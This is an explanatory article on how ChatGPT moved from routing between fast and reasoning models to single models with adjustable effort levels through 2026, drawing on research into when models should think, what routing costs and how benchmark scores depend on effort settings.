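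On 10 June OpenAI replaced model names with effort levels. It renamed Thinking's Standard, Extended and Heavy settings Medium, High and Extra High, and removed Light. Users could choose in settings whether Instant would switch to Medium when a question needed more reasoning. In the same month, paying users of OpenAI's mobile apps became able to hold down the send button to pick a model for a single message without changing their default. The router had made that choice for each message automatically.

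The fast and reasoning models merged on 6 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol began producing both instant and deeper answers for Plus and Pro subscribers, who could set how much it reasoned with a slider. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like extra time on the same answer, without the change in tone that came with a different model. That was hard to achieve with a router between two models, as GPT-4o users had found when the safety router changed their replies mid-chat.

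OpenAI also reported that, on its internal set of financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers with at least one factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. Because this compares a newer model with an older one, it doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from merging the fast and reasoning models.

Automatic switching continued for more than a month after the merger, but it could only change how much GPT-5.6 Sol thought, because there was no longer a second model to switch to. On 14 September OpenAI withdrew it for Plus and Pro users worldwide, keeping only the switches it made for safety. OpenAI says that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level on those plans. At launch, it had told subscribers that similar wording would ensure a reasoned answer.

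GPT-6 kept the merged design when it reached ChatGPT in October. GPT-6 Sol covered every level from Instant to Extra High, while the Pro option used a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 could also begin its answer while it was still thinking or using tools and add to it later, which makes the older choice between answering at once and thinking first less clear-cut. By early December, GPT-6.2 was replacing GPT-6 Sol from Instant to Extra High, while Pro remained on the earlier GPT-6 Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

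OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about which model free users get. According to the release notes for 7 October, Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, from the next day. Moon (2026) also reported the plan to include every tier in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*. But the early December version of OpenAI's help page repeatedly lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for these users. Part of that page still describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming the default", which was true in August, so OpenAI may have updated only the sections on paid plans. Free users more likely get GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI has not resolved the contradiction.

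### Where automatic switching survives

Some organisations still have a version of the old arrangement. The table shows how ChatGPT's plans differed in late 2026.

| Plan | How users get more thinking | Does Instant add thinking to hard questions automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Think button | No |
| Plus | Medium or High | No |
| Pro | Medium, High, Extra High or Pro | No |
| Business | Medium, High, Extra High or Pro | Yes, with a setting to control it |
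| Enterprise and Edu | Levels that the workspace allows | Only in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing |

The Business setting is called Higher intelligence. Automatic reasoning may use up a person's reasoning allowance even while Instant is selected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. An employee could reach the limit without ever choosing longer thinking. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, older models may still redirect messages for safety or for personal finance features, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

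ChatGPT also makes automatic choices for purposes other than adding reasoning. When Pro subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro messages, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 at Medium. Since April 2026, it has also been able to give a "Fast answer" to a common factual question when it has a high-confidence reply ready. Fast answers don't use the user's past chats or memory, and users who want every reply personalised can turn them off.

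ChatGPT Voice still divides work between a fast model and one that reasons more. In July 2026 it moved to GPT-Live-1, a model that could listen and speak at the same time, and in October OpenAI began rolling out its successor, GPT-Live-1.1. According to OpenAI, Voice has been able since September to pass searches and harder questions to a stronger text model, either GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The user chooses the stronger model and its effort level in advance, but the voice system still has to determine which questions need it.

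## What does the design show about inference-time compute?

A chatbot's spending on thinking depends on how many messages get it and how long the model thinks each time. Let *s* be the share of messages that go to the reasoning model. Then

average tokens per message = (1 − *s*) × fast tokens + *s* × thinking tokens.

Suppose a fast answer takes 300 tokens and a reasoned one takes 3,000, including the hidden reasoning. If 1% of messages get a reasoned answer, the average is 327 tokens per message. At 7%, the average rises to 489, about 50% more, and reasoned answers account for 43% of all tokens.

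Shorter reasoning can offset the increase. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens, in tests that included visual reasoning, coding and graduate-level science. Halving the 3,000 tokens lowers the average in the 7% case to 384. An 80% cut lowers it to 321, slightly less than in the 1% case before the cut, so a company could use thinking for seven times as many messages without generating more tokens.

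The token counts here are invented, so the results are not estimates of OpenAI's costs. The 1% and 7% come from Altman's figures for free users, which are shares of users, not of messages. A token also costs more to generate on a larger model, so if gpt-5-thinking was larger than gpt-5-main, its share of the cost was higher than its share of the tokens.

GPT-5's token use varies widely between questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the API's GPT-5 on eight benchmarks about shapes, positions and viewpoints. At medium effort, the model used an average of 1,359 hidden tokens and 104 visible tokens per question. It used about 1,000 hidden tokens or fewer on half the questions but over 4,160 on one in twenty, so a few hard questions can account for much of the bill.

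### What more effort buys

Cai and colleagues also tested GPT-5's four effort levels on 118 spatial puzzles, such as working out how a flat pattern folds into a cube. They capped output at 16,384 tokens and counted an answer as wrong if it hit the cap or took longer than 15 minutes.

| Effort | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 48.3% | 0 | 12 seconds |
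| Low | 54.2% | 1,899 | 54 seconds |
| Medium | 56.8% | 5,860 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| High | 52.5% | 8,567 | 5 minutes 5 seconds |

The first increase in effort, from minimal to low, was the best value. It solved seven more puzzles, using about 32,000 reasoning tokens for each extra correct answer. Going from low to medium solved three more, using about 156,000 tokens for each. At GPT-5's launch price, each extra correct answer cost 32 cents in the first step and $1.56 in the second. The rule for deciding when to think therefore has to apply to each increase in effort, as well as to the initial choice of whether to think. With so few puzzles, though, a difference of three could easily be chance.

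Accuracy dropped at high effort because GPT-5 failed to finish 28 of the 118 puzzles within the limits. It solved 62 of the other 90, or 69%, but that figure can't be compared with the rest of the table because the unfinished puzzles were probably harder than average. Had it finished all 118, its score could have been anywhere from 53% to 76%, so the test does not settle whether GPT-5 reasons better at high effort than at medium. It does show that more effort can lower accuracy when there is a deadline, and much the same applies when a ChatGPT user gives up waiting.

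### Choosing between models

*Beyond GPT-5* (Zhang et al., 2025), published soon after the launch, describes Avengers-Pro, a router that chose among eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The researchers grouped benchmark questions into 60 clusters by meaning and recorded each model's accuracy and cost on each cluster. For a new question, the router found the four nearest clusters and picked the model with the best combined score for accuracy and cost across them. An adjustable parameter set the weight of accuracy relative to cost.

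The test compared the Avengers-Pro router with GPT-5's reasoning model at medium effort, the best single model tested. It did not include ChatGPT's own router. GPT-5 averaged 62.25% across six benchmarks for $47.96. When set to weigh only accuracy, Avengers-Pro averaged 66.66% for $47.13. With more weight on cost, it matched GPT-5's accuracy for $35.05, or 27% less than GPT-5.

About nine-tenths of the accuracy gain came from two of the six benchmarks. The router scored 15 points higher than GPT-5 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 9 points higher on SimpleQA's factual questions. It scored 2 points lower on a test of using tools to help customers. Zhang and colleagues also built the clusters from questions with known answers, drawn from the same benchmarks as the test questions, which gave the method an advantage that a chatbot would lack.

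A router gains accuracy when its models are good at different things. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, beat GPT-5 on SimpleQA. The models behind ChatGPT's router differed less in their strengths. Zhang and colleagues also tested the API version of ChatGPT's fast model, and it scored below the reasoning model on all five benchmarks it could be tested on. Sending a question to the fast model could save time and money, and perhaps produce a reply in a style the user preferred, but it would seldom produce a more accurate answer.

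### Letting the model decide

*HRBench* helps isolate the effect of self-routing because it compares different ways of choosing whether to think within the same model. It covers six open models that can answer with or without thinking. In the prompting method, the prompt includes instructions to judge a question's difficulty and reason accordingly. In the routing method, the model first classifies the question in a separate step, then answers in the chosen mode. In the speculative method, the model starts with a quick answer and switches to thinking if its output shows signs of uncertainty.

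The table gives accuracy and average output tokens for three of the models, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. None of these methods involved extra training.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 40.9%, 16,400 | 67.4%, 3,200 | 73.9%, 8,900 |
| Never think | 42.4%, 5,500 | 63.7%, 1,700 | 72.3%, 2,400 |
| Prompting | 47.6%, 12,400 | 74.7%, 3,300 | 80.8%, 7,400 |
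| Routing | 44.1%, 14,300 | 68.9%, 2,700 | 77.8%, 7,400 |
| Speculative | 45.8%, 21,200 | 75.8%, 4,200 | 74.5%, 10,300 |

Prompting was more accurate than routing on all but the smallest of the six models. That favours letting the model decide as it answers, but routing improved most with training. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B cut token use by 65% for routing, 31% for prompting and 23% for the speculative method. Applied to the figures in the table, these cuts leave about 5,000 tokens for routing and 8,600 for prompting.

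Qwen3.5-9B did better with thinking off than with it always on, mainly because thinking lowered its coding accuracy by about 12 points. Constant thinking was therefore a weak baseline, and a method that beats it on such a model may only be avoiding a mode that works badly.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to choose for itself how much to reason. It began each response with a token that meant answer quickly, reason briefly or reason at length. A correct quick answer earned the largest reward, but the reward shrank as the answer grew longer, so long reasoning was rewarded most on problems that needed it. Training also set strict token limits on the two shorter modes. Without those limits, the model could have chosen the quick-answer token and then reasoned at length anyway.

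The model was trained on competition mathematics and then tested on school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and much harder problems (AIME).

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 | 4.2 times |
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,743 | 2,810 | 1.7 times |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 | 1.1 times |

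The savings were largest on the easy problems, but they came with a loss of accuracy. Kassenaar and colleagues describe this loss as one to two points, although it was five on GSM8K. The model had learned to skip some reasoning that would have helped.

Training a model to route itself requires questions on which more thinking changes the result. Kassenaar and colleagues first tried two modes on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but the model soon settled on one mode for everything. Correct solutions were short, and extra tokens did not help with the problems it could not solve, so the model had nothing to learn from.

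In *CounterRoute*, Jiao, Fetahu and colleagues (2026) worked with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which could already answer in either mode. For some training questions, they had the model produce several answers with thinking and several without, which gave a comparison between modes that ordinary chatbot use lacks. They used the difference in average score to teach the model which mode to prefer, but compared each answer only with others in the same mode, so that a poor answer wouldn't count against a good choice of mode.

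Across nine benchmarks, the trained Qwen3-8B used 51% fewer tokens than the original model with thinking always on, and its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.1%. The trained Qwen3-14B used 41% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 80.1% to 82.4%.

Most of the token saving came from shorter reasoning, not from routing. Jiao and colleagues also used the same data to train versions that always thought, and these learned to reason more briefly too. The self-routing models used only 14% and 8% fewer tokens than those versions. Routing did not explain the higher accuracy either, because the training had improved the smaller model's answers in both modes. Its advantage over its always-thinking counterpart came from a single test of following instructions, on which it scored about 46% whether or not it was made to think.

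Qwen3-8B generally used thinking more often where it helped more. It used thinking on about 90% of graduate-level science questions, where thinking added 21 points, and on under 1% of the instruction-following prompts, where it added almost nothing. But it also used thinking on every GSM8K problem, for a gain of only 4.55 points, and on about a quarter of the questions in a common-sense test on which thinking lowered accuracy.

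Jiao and colleagues suggest that their model thought every time on GSM8K because the problems looked too much like the harder mathematics in its training data. This may not have been a mistake. Thinking lengthened the typical response from 61 words to 210, a minor drawback if a correct answer matters. Kassenaar and colleagues' model did nearly the opposite on the same benchmark, giving up five points to save three-quarters of its tokens. Whether either choice was right depends on the value of a correct answer, which the benchmark does not measure.

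### Routing within a conversation

All these experiments used single questions, whereas ChatGPT's router had to choose a model for every message in a conversation. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in *MultiTurnRoute*, using five Qwen3 models of different sizes and real chatbot conversations. In one collection, WildChat, 58.7% of the messages depended on what came before, meaning that removing the earlier conversation lowered the quality of the answer by at least 3 points on a 10-point scale. For example, a good answer to "What should I eat?" may change if the user has been discussing COVID symptoms.

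Switching models partway through a conversation also adds cost, because a model can reuse its stored processing of earlier messages, but a different model has to read them all again. Xue and colleagues cite prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million stored ones. At those rates, a 20,000-token conversation costs 6 cents to read from the beginning and 0.6 cents to reuse from storage. Switching to a model with a lower list price can therefore cost more than staying with the current one.

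Their router accounted for both the earlier messages and the stored work. On WildChat, it matched the strongest model's quality at a cost 20.3% lower than the best rival router's. Its cost advantage over a router that used only the latest message grew as conversations got longer.

OpenAI has not described how ChatGPT handled the cached computation from earlier in a conversation when it switched between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Two different models could not have shared this cache, so each switch probably required some extra computation. A single model can in principle keep its cache when its reasoning effort changes, which is a practical advantage of the design OpenAI adopted in August 2026.

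### How far the results apply to ChatGPT

These studies are limited more by their questions than by their model sizes. Kassenaar and colleagues used a very small model, but *HRBench* includes one with 1.1 trillion parameters and still finds benefits from choosing when to think. Nearly all the questions have answers that a program can check, unlike much of what people ask ChatGPT for, such as advice or a redrafted email. Training a model to judge when thinking improves an email would require a way to measure the email's quality, and the obvious measure, user preference, is unreliable.

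The percentages apply even less well to ChatGPT, because most of the studies measure savings against a model that reasons before every answer, which ChatGPT never did. In the invented example at the start of this section, reasoning every time would take 3,000 tokens per message, but a router that sends 7% of messages to the reasoning model already cuts the average to 489. Self-routing would have to use fewer than 489 tokens per message to improve on the router. None of these experiments compares OpenAI's router with its later merged model, so they cannot show how much computation the merger saved, if any.

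The direction of the results is more likely to hold. Savings should be largest on easy questions and small on hard ones. A model that learns to think less will probably also get some questions wrong that it used to get right.

### Why Qwen split its hybrid model

In April 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3, a single model that could answer with or without thinking. On 21 July, Alibaba announced that it would instead train separate models for the two modes to get the best quality from each, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. By the end of the month it had also released a smaller pair, which Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called a reversal of the April design. When he asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, the thinking model planned each part carefully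 but produced a worse picture than the non-thinking one.

Junyang Lin, the former head of the Qwen team, later explained the split in *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*. He still thought merging the modes was right in concept, and that ideally a model would automatically adjust how much it reasons to suit each question. The difficulty was the training data, since a good model for quick answers is direct, brief and consistent in format, while a good reasoning model spends more tokens on hard problems and explores alternatives. Lin conceded that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merger against better data, according to a copy of the essay posted by WaytoAGI.

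Poorly chosen data can make the thinking mode long-winded and indecisive, and the quick mode less crisp, less reliable and more expensive, according to the version republished by NetEase. *HRBench* reports that Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 12,800 tokens per AIME problem even with thinking turned off.

Lin also gave a commercial reason. Many business customers wanted a cheap, fast and predictable model for large batches of routine work, such as labelling text or extracting data from documents. They knew these jobs needed little reasoning, so a model that could also think at length offered them no clear benefit. Separate models also let the team work on each mode independently, an advantage that Anyscale's Robert Nishihara saw in routing too. The commercial argument is weaker for ChatGPT, whose users asked a much wider mix of questions and had less idea how much thinking each one needed.

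Qwen has since returned to the combined design for at least some models. *HRBench* lists the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, along with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5, as models with a switch for thinking. The split therefore looks more like a response to the difficulty of training Qwen3 than evidence that one model cannot do both jobs well. However, a user or developer still has to set the switch, so the design falls short of the self-routing that Lin described as the ideal.

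### What a benchmark score refers to

A score for "GPT-5" is incomplete because the system can use very different amounts of computation under that name. OpenAI's launch scores came from the reasoning model at high effort, while most ChatGPT messages went to the fast model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Zhang and colleagues measured 74% for the API version of ChatGPT's fast model and 85% for the reasoning model at medium effort. If a router had sent a random half of the questions to each model, the system would have scored about 79%.

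OpenAI reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and with thinking, about 80% less likely than o3's. The two percentages have different baselines, so the difference between them does not show how much thinking reduced errors.

Testing a system at high effort is a reasonable way to find out what it can do at its best. That matters most for dangerous abilities, since someone trying to misuse a model can choose the highest setting. OpenAI distinguished between its models in this way when it applied its "High" capability classification for biology and chemistry to GPT-5 thinking by name. Someone deciding whether to trust a quick reply in ChatGPT learns more from a score at the setting they use.

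Researchers should also report the limits they set on an answer's length and time. Cai and colleagues found that a 2,048-token cap cut off more than half of GPT-5's answers on the full set of spatial puzzles, so they raised it to 16,384. Even then, xAI's Grok 4 ran out of tokens on more than 300 of the 1,180 puzzles, so its score partly measured how long it reasoned.

Reporting the effort setting became more important once OpenAI merged the models. In 2025, the names gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking at least showed whether an answer was quick or reasoned. GPT-5.6 Sol produced both kinds of answer under one name, and OpenAI has changed how much thinking ChatGPT's labels stand for. A score from ChatGPT therefore needs a date as well as a model and a thinking level.
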